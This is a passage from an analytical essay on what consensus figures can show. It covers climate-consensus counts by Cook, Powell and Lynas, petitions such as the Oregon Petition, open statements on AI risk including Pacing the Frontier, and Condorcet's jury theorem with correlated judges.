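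Headline writers have even more freedom with the forecasts than with the climate claims, because they can set the threshold at any probability. Suppose ten researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60 percent. Then 90 percent of them think it could happen, 60 percent see at least a 5 percent chance, and 10 percent think it more likely than not. Publishing all ten estimates would let readers choose their own threshold.

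## Whether the climate estimates converge, and the claim of above 99 percent

By 2016 researchers had published more than a dozen estimates of agreement on human-caused warming. That April, John Cook and researchers from six other studies (those led by Oreskes, Doran, Anderegg, Verheggen, Stenhouse and Carlton) published a synthesis of the results. They concluded that 90 to 100 percent of publishing climate scientists agreed that humans were causing recent warming, and that agreement rose with expertise.

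The table shows the main studies with separate figures for experts and groups the results by claim. It includes a 2015 Pew Research Center survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

| Claim | Study | Everyone | Publishing climate experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans contribute to the warming | Doran and Zimmerman | 82% | 97% |
| | Carlton | 92% | 97% |
| | Stenhouse | 73% | 93% |
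| Humans caused most of it | Anderegg | 66% | 97% |
| | Verheggen | 84–86% | 89–91% |
| | Pew | 87% | 93% |
| | Stenhouse | 52% | 78% |

In every row, experts agree more than the whole group does. Chance could explain the differences among the three expert figures on the weaker claim, but not on the stronger claim, where they range from 78 to 97 percent. The synthesis kept its minimum at 90 percent partly by combining Stenhouse's 93 percent, which is for the weaker claim, with other studies' figures for the stronger one.

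The range of 90 to 100 percent also covers only studies by the synthesis's authors. Other researchers had found agreement of 88.5 percent among American climate scientists in 2005, 83.5 percent in Bray and von Storch's 2008 survey, and 67 percent in a 1991 Gallup poll. The synthesis listed these results but left them out of the range. While it was in press, its co-author Skuce gave the range for publishing climatologists as 84 to 98 percent in *James Powell is wrong about the 99.99% AGW consensus* (2016).

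In *Climate consensus research is the worst, most invalid research ever published*, the social psychologist Duarte (2026) trusts only surveys of scientists and puts agreement that humans caused most or all of the warming at 78 to 84 percent. The 84 percent comes from Lichter's 2007 survey, which asked only whether human-induced warming was occurring. Duarte thinks a good survey in 2026 might find 95 percent or more, because doubters have probably retired or left the field.

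### Tol's subgroups

The synthesis was a reply to Richard Tol, who wrote in *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* that Cook's 97 percent differed from earlier results. According to Skeptical Science's *It's settled*, Tol made the figure look like an outlier by comparing it with sub-samples of earlier surveys, such as the separate professions in Doran's. Agreement in his sub-samples ranged from 7 to 100 percent. His objection was, in effect, that 97 percent matches only the groups with the highest agreement.

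Cook and his co-authors answered that they had chosen groups by expertise, not opinion. The 7 percent came from a group in Verheggen's survey that the researchers had invited because its members were known to be unconvinced, so the selection itself made the figure low.

That answer addresses the 7 percent, but not how much expertise is enough. The synthesis defined experts as scientists who had published peer-reviewed climate research. Looser thresholds lower agreement from 97 to about 90 percent on Anderegg's list and from 97 to 89 percent in Zimmerman's survey, still a large majority in both.

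### How independent the estimates are

According to Skeptical Science's *Consensus on consensus hits half a million downloads*, scientists become more confident when studies with independent methods reach similar conclusions. The climate studies are only partly independent. Cook led the abstract count and also worked on Verheggen's survey. His search covered the phrase and years that Oreskes used, so most of her 928 papers should be among his 11,944. Bray and von Storch invited authors from Oreskes's count to take their 2008 survey. Verheggen's team took some names from the list that Anderegg's team used and others from Cook's papers. Stenhouse and Carlton both adapted Zimmerman's questions.

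A standard formula shows how much this could matter. If k estimates have errors of similar size, and ρ is the correlation between any two of those errors, then:

Equivalent number of independent estimates = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Seven estimates with a correlation of 0.2 between them provide about as much information as three independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide less than two independent estimates would, and adding more studies of the same kind would never raise the equivalent number above two. Nobody has measured the correlation for the climate studies.

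Errors are probably more correlated between two surveys than between a survey and a count of papers. Sceptics who ignore questionnaires could distort every survey in the same direction, but they wouldn't change how volunteers read abstracts, and volunteers who see endorsement where there is none wouldn't change a survey. These unrelated errors would have to coincide to make a divided field look near-unanimous under both methods, so the agreement between surveys and abstracts deserves real weight. However, it doesn't rule out gatekeeping by journals, which would remove doubters from the abstracts, the lists of prolific authors and the "publishing experts" in the surveys.

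The match at 97 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of abstracts that endorse a view can differ from the share of people who hold it. James Lawrence Powell, a geochemist, averaged eight of the expert figures in the synthesis and got 92 percent. Together the studies are good evidence that about nine in ten publishing climate scientists, or more, accept that humans contribute to warming, but they aren't precise enough to show whether the share is 93 or 98 percent.

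### Counting only rejections

Powell thinks that the true figure is far above 97 percent. Powell began counting in 2012, reasoning that any disagreement based on hard evidence would appear in peer-reviewed journals. He counts the articles that reject human-caused warming and treats all others as accepting it. In the earlier notation:

Powell's share = 1 − R / (E + R + U + N)

Powell found five rejections among 24,210 articles from 2013 and 2014, so 99.98 percent of the articles were not rejections. Four of the 69,406 authors wrote those five articles, and *Climate Scientists Virtually Unanimous* (2015) used the author count to reach its figure of more than 99.99 percent. Koop (2019), in *No room for denialists*, reported that Powell had found no rejections in 11,602 articles from January to August 2019. In *Consensus Methodology*, Powell extended the search to all 21,813 articles from that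 year and again found none.

Powell read the titles of 21,813 articles and went on to the abstract only if a title suggested doubt. He counted an article as a rejection only if it stated clearly that the theory was false or that something else explained the warming better. In one of the articles, Varotsos and Efstathiou concluded from satellite temperatures that it was "not possible to reliably support" the presence of human-caused warming. Powell classed this as a discrepancy for the theory to explain, not as a rejection. Under Cook's rules the article would have counted at least as uncertain, so the figure of exactly 100 percent depends on a strict definition of rejection.

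Powell's main argument for the rule is that scientists rarely endorse the leading theory of their field. He found no endorsements or rejections in 261 abstracts from a journal of evolutionary biology, 100 articles on lunar craters or 500 on plate tectonics. He also noted that Cook's volunteers had rated six abstracts by the climate scientist James Hansen as taking no position, although Hansen clearly accepted human-caused warming. Powell argued that anyone with evidence against the theory would be eager to publish it.

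### What silence can show

Skuce, Cook and six colleagues replied in 2017. Summarizing their case on Skeptical Science, Skuce argued that Powell's rule is circular, because Powell assumes near-universal acceptance to count silent abstracts as acceptance. He added that the rule misses implicit rejections, which were more common than explicit ones in Cook's study. Authors who rated their own papers for Cook classed 1.8 percent as rejecting human-caused warming, but only 24 of the 11,944 abstracts, or 0.2 percent, rejected it explicitly. If the self-rated papers were typical, Powell's rule would have missed about nine in ten rejections.

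Powell's rule also counts abstracts by the sceptic Roy Spencer that take no position as acceptance, though Powell called Spencer a special case. Skuce in turn accepted that authors are more likely to mention a result against the consensus in an abstract than a routine endorsement of it, because the former is news. Cook's method may therefore have overstated the share of rejections.

Whether silence indicates acceptance depends on what a doubter would have written in the same place:

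Odds that a silent author accepts = odds among all authors × (share of accepters who stay silent / share of doubters who stay silent)

Powell's rule works well for a theory that goes unmentioned because it is settled. Suppose that 99 percent of geologists accept plate tectonics, and that 90 percent of those who accept it don't mention it in a paper on volcanoes. A doubter writing on volcanoes would need another explanation for where they occur, so perhaps only 5 percent of doubters would stay silent. Silence would then raise the odds that an author accepts the theory from 99:1 to almost 1,800:1.

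If none of 1,000 papers on dental fillings rejects plate tectonics, Powell's rule implies that dentists accept it unanimously. The rule also implies that they unanimously accept the opposite theory, that the continents have never moved, because none of the papers rejects that either. Dentists who accept plate tectonics and dentists who doubt it are equally likely to leave it out of a paper on fillings, so its absence does not change the odds that a dentist accepts it.

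Skuce's team wanted to show that Cook's method could detect agreement on a settled theory. They read 331 abstracts from two geology journals and found none that explicitly endorsed plate tectonics and none that rejected it. But 95 used parts of the theory, such as subduction, without questioning them. Counting these as implicit endorsements gives 95 out of 95, or 100 percent. The same test on the dental papers would give zero out of zero, so counting implicit endorsements can distinguish a settled theory from an irrelevant one, which Powell's rule can't do.

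Climate papers cover both the causes of recent warming and its effects. An author who doubts the human role can hardly write about the causes without showing it, but can easily write about the effects. In Cook's self-ratings, about 54 percent of the 1,342 papers that authors rated as endorsing human-caused warming had abstracts that took no position. Of the 39 that authors rated as rejecting it, between 41 and 72 percent did. These shares are similar, so an abstract that takes no position is weak evidence either way in this literature. That favours Cook's decision to leave such abstracts out over Powell's decision to count them as acceptance.

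### Four sceptical papers in 2,718

Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, updated Cook's count and used Powell's rule for their main calculation. They searched for English-language articles from 2012 to November 2020, using "climate change" as a search phrase without requiring "global" before it, and found 88,125 papers. Lynas rated a random sample of 3,000 abstracts on Cook's scale, with authors and journals hidden. The team removed 282 papers that were not about climate. Of the rest, 845 endorsed human-caused warming, 1,869 took no position and four rejected it.

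The table applies the same calculations to both studies.

| Calculation | Cook, 1991–2011 | Lynas, 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements as a share of all papers | 32.6% | 31.1% |
| Endorsements as a share of position-takers | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Papers that do not reject, as a share of all papers | 99.3% | 99.85% |
| Papers stating that humans caused most of the warming, as a share of those giving an amount | 88% | 95% (19 of 20) |

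The change of formula accounts for much of the apparent rise from "97 percent" to "above 99 percent", since Cook's data also give more than 99 percent under Powell's rule. But rejections did become rarer. At Cook's rate, Lynas's sample should have contained about 18, but it contained four, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Differences in the search and the rating may have contributed. Lynas did all the rating himself, so there is no measure of agreement between readers, and he counted any abstract that mentioned future emissions scenarios as an explicit endorsement.

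To find more dissent, the team wrote software that scored all 88,125 papers for words, such as "cosmic" and "rays", that were common in the abstracts Cook's volunteers had rated as sceptical. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers they found 28 sceptical ones, including one of the four from the random sample. Together, the two searches found 31 sceptical papers, and if there were no others, 99.96 percent of the 88,125 would not be sceptical. But the software had missed three of the four in the random sample, so many others probably remain. Scaling up the random sample gives an estimate of about 120 sceptical papers in total, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 30 to 300.

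At Lynas's rate, Powell's 21,813 articles from 2019 should have included about 30 sceptical papers, but he found none. Two of Lynas's four sceptical papers were only implicit rejections, which Powell doesn't count, but he probably also missed some because he read mainly titles.

Lynas and colleagues reported that Cook's narrower search phrases would have missed most of the sceptical papers they found, and suggested that his study might have missed some too. It probably did, but that need not have biased his percentage, because his phrases missed about 60 percent of all the 30,627 papers that the wider search returns for 1991 to 2011.

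### Sceptical papers with neutral abstracts

Dentelski, Damari and colleagues (2023), in *Ninety-Nine Percent?*, objected that Lynas had counted every paper that did not reject the claim as endorsing it. They argued that his data only place the consensus between 32 and 99.8 percent. (The lower limit should be 31 percent, because they left 47 papers that were not about climate among the endorsements.) They also objected that Lynas's study blurs the claim that humans cause some of the warming with the claim that they cause most of it. The last row of the table supports this second objection, since only 20 abstracts said how much of the warming humans cause.

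Dentelski and colleagues' most useful contribution was to test how often sceptical papers look neutral. They took 50 papers from lists on sceptics' websites, confirmed from the full text that each rejected the consensus, and had two people rate the abstracts on Lynas's scale. By the average of the two ratings, 54 percent of the abstracts appeared neutral or implicitly supportive. The researchers think authors tone down their abstracts to avoid annoying reviewers, as Nir Shaviv said he had done. The raters chose the same level for only 42 percent of the abstracts (kappa 0.19), though these abstracts were unusually hard to rate.

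This result can be used to correct Lynas's figure. If s is the share of sceptical papers that are recognizable from their abstracts, and no endorsement is mistaken for a rejection, the earlier misclassification formula becomes:

True share of sceptical papers = observed share / s

| Basis for s | s | Sceptical papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell's assumption | 1.00 | 0.15% | 99.85% |
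| Dentelski, average ratings | 0.46 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| Cook's self-ratings (at most) | 0.31 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Dentelski, most lenient ratings | 0.12 | 1.2% | 98.8% |

Dentelski's team were right that abstracts hide dissent, but sceptical papers are so rare that missing seven out of eight of them would hardly change the result. With the lowest value of s and the upper end of Lynas's confidence interval, about 97 percent of papers are still not sceptical.

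Not all of those other papers are acceptances, however. Duarte found that Lynas's sample included a paper on solvents for revealing fingerprints, whose abstract mentions a European regulation on global warming, and others on steel slag and refrigerated warehouses. Like the dental papers, they enlarge the denominator without adding information about the cause of warming. If only one in ten of the 2,718 papers had been relevant, including all four rejections, the result would have been 98.5 percent. Lynas's count supports the conclusion that very few recent papers reject human-caused warming, but not that more than 99 percent of climate scientists accept it.

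Carbon Brief's *Introducing Project Cosmos* (2026) describes a database that makes a larger count possible. It contains 1.8 million publications, with abstracts, that nobody has yet coded by position. Carbon Brief, a climate news website, built it from the works that IPCC reports cite, the works that cite those reports, the contents of 22 climate journals, and the references in all these sources. This method needs no search phrase, but it could miss dissenting papers that other researchers do not cite. Powell found that most of the rejecting articles had few citations and several had none.

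## Petitions and open statements as evidence of agreement

A petition gives the number of supporters but no total to compare it with, so it can't show what share of experts agree. A missing name is also hard to interpret, because the person may reject the claim, object to one clause, distrust the organisers or never have seen the petition.

A signed petition or open statement can show that qualified people hold a view, and who they are. One climatologist's signature on a petition disputing the consensus is enough to refute the claim that no climatologist doubts it. If the names are genuine and the signers mean what they sign, the list also gives a minimum number of supporters. It can't show what share of a field agrees, although organisers and journalists often cite it as if it did.

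### The Oregon Petition

Arthur Robinson, a chemist who runs the small Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, circulated the best-known climate petition in 1998 and again in 2007. Signers urge the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, and declare that there is "no convincing scientific evidence" that human emissions are causing, or will in the foreseeable future cause, catastrophic heating of the atmosphere. Robinson argued in Minnesota Daily's *Climate change petition pits scientists against each other* that with 31,000 names nobody could "continue to contend that there is a consensus".

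Signers needed only an undergraduate degree in a science-related field, according to Snopes' *30000 scientists reject climate change*. Of the 31,487 signers, 9,029 had a doctorate, while 12,715 (40 percent) had only a bachelor's degree or equivalent. DeSmog's *The 30,000 Global Warming Petition is Easily-Debunked Propaganda* (2009) lists 39 signers in climatology, 113 in atmospheric science and 341 in meteorology, using figures from Robinson's own website. Together, these climate-related fields account for 1.6 percent of signers. Outsiders can't easily check these numbers, because the website doesn't match names to fields.

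During the first round, pranksters added the names of a member of the Spice Girls and characters from Star Wars. Robinson conceded that he could not filter out fakes with thousands of signatures arriving, and he later accepted signatures only by post. His mailing also included an article laid out to look like a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The academy publicly disowned it (Skeptical Science, *The tricks employed by the flawed OISM Petition Project*), but some recipients may have signed believing that the academy was behind the petition.

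In 2001 Scientific American tested part of the list by taking a random sample of 30 from the 1,400 signers who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related science. It identified 26 and tried to contact them. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six would no longer sign it, three didn't remember it, one had died and five never answered. Of the 11 who still agreed, one was an active climate researcher and two others had relevant expertise. The magazine estimated that about 200 climate researchers supported the petition. Scaling three of the 20 replies up to 1,400 people gives roughly that number, but with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 500. So the petition does show that some informed dissent existed.

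### From signers to a share

Skeptical Science divides the 31,487 signers by the 10.6 million people who had earned a qualifying US degree since 1970–71, and gets 0.3 percent. Another calculation on the same page, based on degrees awarded, gives 0.25 percent. The article then turns to the views of the other 99.75 percent, which the petition didn't record. Counting them all as opponents would repeat the mistake Legates and colleagues made in their 0.3 percent recount of Cook's abstracts, when they counted abstracts that took no position as disagreement. One reader objected below the article that choosing the largest possible denominator was almost as bad as being impressed by the number of signatures.

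If nobody signs a claim they reject, then:

Share who agree = signers / (eligible people × share of those agreeing who sign)

For the Oregon Petition, the result depends entirely on the last term:

| Share of those agreeing who signed | Implied share of graduates who agree |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.3% | 99% |

Knowing how many people Robinson had written to would narrow this range, but he refused to say. Another reader quotes him as telling the journal Nature that he refused because opponents would claim that "the rest of the recipients are against us". He was right that recipients who didn't sign weren't necessarily opposed. But according to the magazine Skeptic, the petition's website made the opposite inference, that if American scientists had any consensus, the number of signers showed that it was against the idea of human-caused warming.

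Comparing only people with doctorates is slightly more informative. Nature put the number of Americans with doctorates in science or engineering at more than half a million, so the 9,029 signers with doctorates were less than 2 percent of them. That is about six times the headline share, but still only a minimum for the share who agree.

Statements by supporters of the climate consensus have the same gap. In December 2009, after someone broke into the University of East Anglia's email system and released climate researchers' messages, 1,700 British scientists signed a declaration of confidence in the evidence. *Links to source documents*, a catalogue of such statements, includes it. The signers, from 67 universities and 55 other institutions, affirmed that global warming is "due primarily to human activities". This claim is clearer than Robinson's because it isn't tied to a treaty and uses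 no word as vague as "catastrophic", but nobody knows how many British scientists saw the declaration and declined to sign.

The Oregon Petition has more than 18 times as many signatures as the British declaration, largely because of who was eligible to sign and how long the organisers kept collecting. In 2005 an archaeologist took four days to gather 7,733 scientists' signatures in support of evolution by word of mouth.

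### Four statements about AI

The main public statements about AI risk have drawn signatories from very different groups. Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and the institute's later statement on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists selected experts and public figures. Only employees of companies that build the most advanced models could sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

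| Statement | What signers call for | Checks on names | Signers | Best denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | That AI companies "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Weak at launch, stricter later | 31,810 | None |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Work email addresses, then individual review | Hundreds | None |
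| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Email check, filters and human review | 134,015 | None |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" | Readers can look up named signers but not anonymous ones | 1,171 | About 26,000 employees of three companies |

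Like the Oregon Petition, the pause letter attracted false signatures. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Bill Gates appeared at the top of an early version. The Future of Life Institute confirmed to Pirate Wires that both signatures were fake, according to *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported that the names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had also appeared. The institute now confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review every published name. These checks can remove impostors, but they don't show how many people declined to sign.

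The Center for AI Safety published only the names of signatories who met a standard its organisers set, because they thought this would give the statement more authority. The list is therefore good evidence that some of the most eminent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were willing to put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war, but poor evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Its division into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures" is also loose, since the scientists include a director of marketing science at Meta.

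Counting signatures within a group chosen in advance would at least show what share of that group signed. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and two of the three signed. Three people can't represent a field, but anyone could do the same count for all the authors at a large AI conference. It would still be unclear whether those who didn't sign disagreed.

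Unusually, the superintelligence statement makes "broad scientific consensus" a condition for lifting the ban. A government that adopted it would need to measure that consensus, and would have to decide which scientists to ask, what to ask them and how much agreement is enough, because the statement doesn't specify any of these.

### Four percent of employees

Pacing the Frontier comes closest to having a usable denominator, meaning a count of the people who could have signed. On the evening of its release, Andrew Trask compared the number of signers with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

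| Employer | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are rough because the counts of signers and employees both include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers. The Google row may also mix two groups, since some signers work in other parts of Google, whose whole workforce is far larger than 10,219.

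*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, as seeing "such strong consensus" in the signatures. A share of 4 percent neither establishes nor refutes a consensus. If half of the Anthropic employees who agreed had signed, about 20 percent of the staff would agree, and if one in ten had signed, 98 percent would. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, so a missing signature from an employee of either company is weak evidence of opposition.

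The fivefold gap between Anthropic and Google is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, or more of them may have received the link from a colleague. Their chief executive had also signed, which may have encouraged them to do the same.

The senior signatories are more informative than the percentage. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders, all of whom have access to unreleased systems that outside experts can't see. Their signatures show that some people in a good position to judge, at competing companies, are concerned about losing control of AI.

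### What signers meant

People can sign the same statement for opposite reasons. Pacing the Frontier does not call for slowing down now. thezvi, who supports it, thinks part of its wording is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, told Nolan that the many signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Yet Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Another OpenAI signer, Vie McCoy, was not in favour of stopping.

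Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is extreme, complained that the text was "softpedaling". Weak wording attracts more signatures but makes each one weaker evidence of what the signer believes. A signature on this text shows agreement with little more than the weakest of the AI claims set out earlier, that AI may do serious harm.

For *Why They're Worried*, the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signers of the pause letter what they had meant by signing. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope that a six-month pause would happen, and by the students' account most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both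 the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the letter to have public impact.

The interviewees were a small, self-selected group, and the most committed signers may have felt less need to explain themselves. Still, the replies show that the 31,810 signatures cannot all be counted as endorsements of the text. Most interviewees worried about matters such as misinformation, fraud and concentrated power. Phillip Isola of MIT, who was most worried about AI weapons, also signed the extinction statement. He may have signed that too because he feared a war fought with AI, whereas many readers would assume that he feared AI escaping human control.

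Signers may also have motives that have little to do with the claim. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the main suspicions about Pacing the Frontier. One is that established companies want rules that would keep out new competitors. Another is that the executives who signed are acting in bad faith, since they could slow their own companies down. Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "They could just stop." The statement's answer is that any company that slows down alone will lose ground to its competitors. Both suspicions apply less to ordinary engineers, who don't set company policy and might lose income if growth slowed.

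Pressure from employers could encourage or discourage signing. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg complained on the day of the statement's release that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", so signing there may have taken more conviction. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 signers, including 62 from Meta and 267 who were anonymous. Anonymity protects employees from pressure, but it also means that readers must trust the organisers that these people exist. A much larger share of anonymous signers at one company than at another would be a rough sign of how risky employees thought it was to sign.

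### Statements against the warnings

Critics of these statements also select themselves. LeCun publicly opposed the pause letter. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that some of the experts cited in the letter disowned it, and that critics accused the Future of Life Institute of putting imagined apocalyptic scenarios ahead of more immediate concerns. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan dismissed the letter's "sci-fi AI dangers" in the title of their published reply. These objections show that some informed people reject the emphasis on catastrophe. But someone who objects to the letter because they think present harms deserve priority may still see some chance of extinction, so opposition to the letter can't be counted as rejection of the risk.

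Four days before Pacing the Frontier, Microsoft and other companies published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By early August it had 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe and that relying on a few of them concentrates risk. Many of these companies sell chips or computing power and would gain from wider use of AI. The letter concerns who should have access to models, so a company can support it without denying catastrophic risk, and OpenAI backed both this letter and Pacing the Frontier.

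Researchers who fear extinction from AI have an obvious reason to collect signatures, while those who consider the idea science fiction may see nothing to campaign against unless a law or a pause threatens their work. A shorter list of sceptics therefore wouldn't show that fewer researchers are sceptical.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", as quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Elon Musk wrote that he was right. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible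 loss of control in the very near term".

These statements are more explicit than any of the four collective ones, so they leave less doubt about what each person believes. But they are even weaker evidence of how many researchers agree, because the speakers chose to come forward and journalists chose whom to quote. A researcher who leaves an AI company with no fears about extinction is unlikely to be interviewed about leaving.

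Some people have also given more than one of these warnings. Coxon had signed Pacing the Frontier in July, and at least 15 of its other signers, including Amodei, had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Adding up the names from successive statements would count these people more than once.

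## When agreement among scientists is evidence that a claim is true

If a survey establishes that nearly all the scientists in a field accept a claim, an outsider who concludes from this that the claim is true relies on three premises. The scientists must be competent, meaning that they are right more often than wrong on questions of this kind. Their judgments must be at least partly independent. And they must respond to evidence, meaning that different evidence would probably have led them to a different conclusion.

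### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out what the first two premises imply. Suppose that each of n people answers a yes-or-no question, that each has the same probability p of being right, and that their errors are independent. For an odd number of people:

Chance that the majority is right = sum over all k > n/2 of [ n! / (k! (n − k)!) ] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

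If p, each person's chance of being right, is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100 percent. When each person is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right 98 percent of the time. If p is below one half, the majority's chance of being right falls toward zero as the group grows. When each person is right 40 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right 2 percent of the time.

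The theorem is an imperfect model of scientific consensus. If 101 scientists were each right 60 percent of the time and erred independently, they would usually split about 61 to 40. If 98 of them agree, either each is right far more than 60 percent of the time or something has influenced them all. That influence may be good evidence or a shared mistake.

### How shared influences shrink the group

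Scientists can share influences without consulting one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common evidence, concepts and methods among the causes of correlated judgments, even when people vote in secret. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Their formula is the one applied earlier to overlapping climate studies.

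The table applies it to 1,000 scientists who are each right 60 percent of the time. The last column is approximate because it treats the group as having only the equivalent number of members.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.2, even a million scientists are worth only five.

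Real experts often give very similar answers. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites average correlations of 0.60 among 13 *Time* magazine staff who forecast its advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and up to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures can't be used directly in the formula, which requires the correlation between experts' errors, because they measure the correlation between estimates, and accurate experts also agree. Nobody can calculate the correlation between errors without knowing the right answers.

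Discussion can correct individual mistakes and still make a group's answers less varied. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave arithmetic problems to teams of up to 30 copies of a language model. When the copies saw one another's answers, they corrected more errors than they introduced. But the answers of 30 copies were then only as varied as about 1.8 independent answers, compared with about six when each copy reconsidered alone. The teams that shared answers were no more accurate than teams whose members had worked alone.

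However, scientists who divide up the work and rely on each other's results can learn more than the same people working in isolation, as the philosopher Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013). Whether the evidence for a consensus comes from independent sources matters more than whether the scientists work independently.

A group's accuracy is limited by its evidence, even if the group has no other weakness. In a later version of the theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the majority's chance of being right levels off as the group grows. The limit is the probability that the shared evidence favours the truth, plus half the probability that it favours neither side. If the evidence is misleading on one question in ten and favours the truth on the other nine, even a very large group will be right only 90 percent of the time.

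### Miller's three conditions

Miller asks when knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus. His main example of a mistaken consensus is the belief, held for about 30 years from the mid-1950s, that excess stomach acid causes peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria cause them, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies profited from selling antacids for a chronic illness. These influences were largely independent but all favoured the same wrong answer. To help overturn the consensus, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics.

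Miller proposes three conditions, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- The scientists share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying. Otherwise they may agree only on words. Miller cites the document from a 1994 United Nations population conference, whose supporters could interpret terms such as "reproductive rights" in different ways.
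- Several different lines of evidence appear to support the claim, and the scientists have not ignored or suppressed contrary evidence.
- The people who agree are socially diverse. Suppose that many kinds of study found passive smoking harmless, and it then emerged that tobacco companies had helped to fund them all. The evidence would look as consistent as before, but the funding might now explain the consensus better than knowledge does.

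A survey can help test the third of these, although a consensus figure doesn't measure any of them directly. In the 2019 survey by Myers and colleagues, 84 percent of economic geologists said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. Any financial interest they had in coal or oil would probably have biased them against that answer, so their agreement is better evidence than the same percentage from a group with no such interest.

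### Oreskes on being wrong

In her 2007 chapter, Oreskes accepted that the climate consensus could be wrong. She thought citizens should ask whether there was any reason to think it was, and she answered that question by describing the evidence instead of citing her count of abstracts.

Scientists had predicted the warming before they could measure it clearly. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius expected it from the physics of carbon dioxide, and in 1965 Roger Revelle and his colleagues wrote that it might be measurable by 2000. In 1980 Suki Manabe predicted that warming would be strongest near the poles, because melting ice exposes darker ground or water that absorbs more sunlight. Observations later confirmed this.

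A successful prediction can still come from a wrong theory. Oreskes gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who correctly predicted in the 1840s that handwashing would reduce deaths after childbirth, but thought the cause was matter that doctors carried from corpses, when it was germs. She therefore gives weight to independent kinds of evidence. Thermometers, tree rings, ice cores, boreholes and corals all show that the planet has warmed, while the case for a human cause depends more on the physics and on the pattern of the warming.

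She suggests that her strongest argument may be that opponents have repeatedly tried to refute the consensus and failed. But earlier in the chapter she says that most of these opponents do no new research. Failed attempts to refute a theory are convincing evidence for it only if capable people made them with good data, so the work of climate scientists who tested the theory themselves should count for more than the opponents' failures.

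### The case against counting heads

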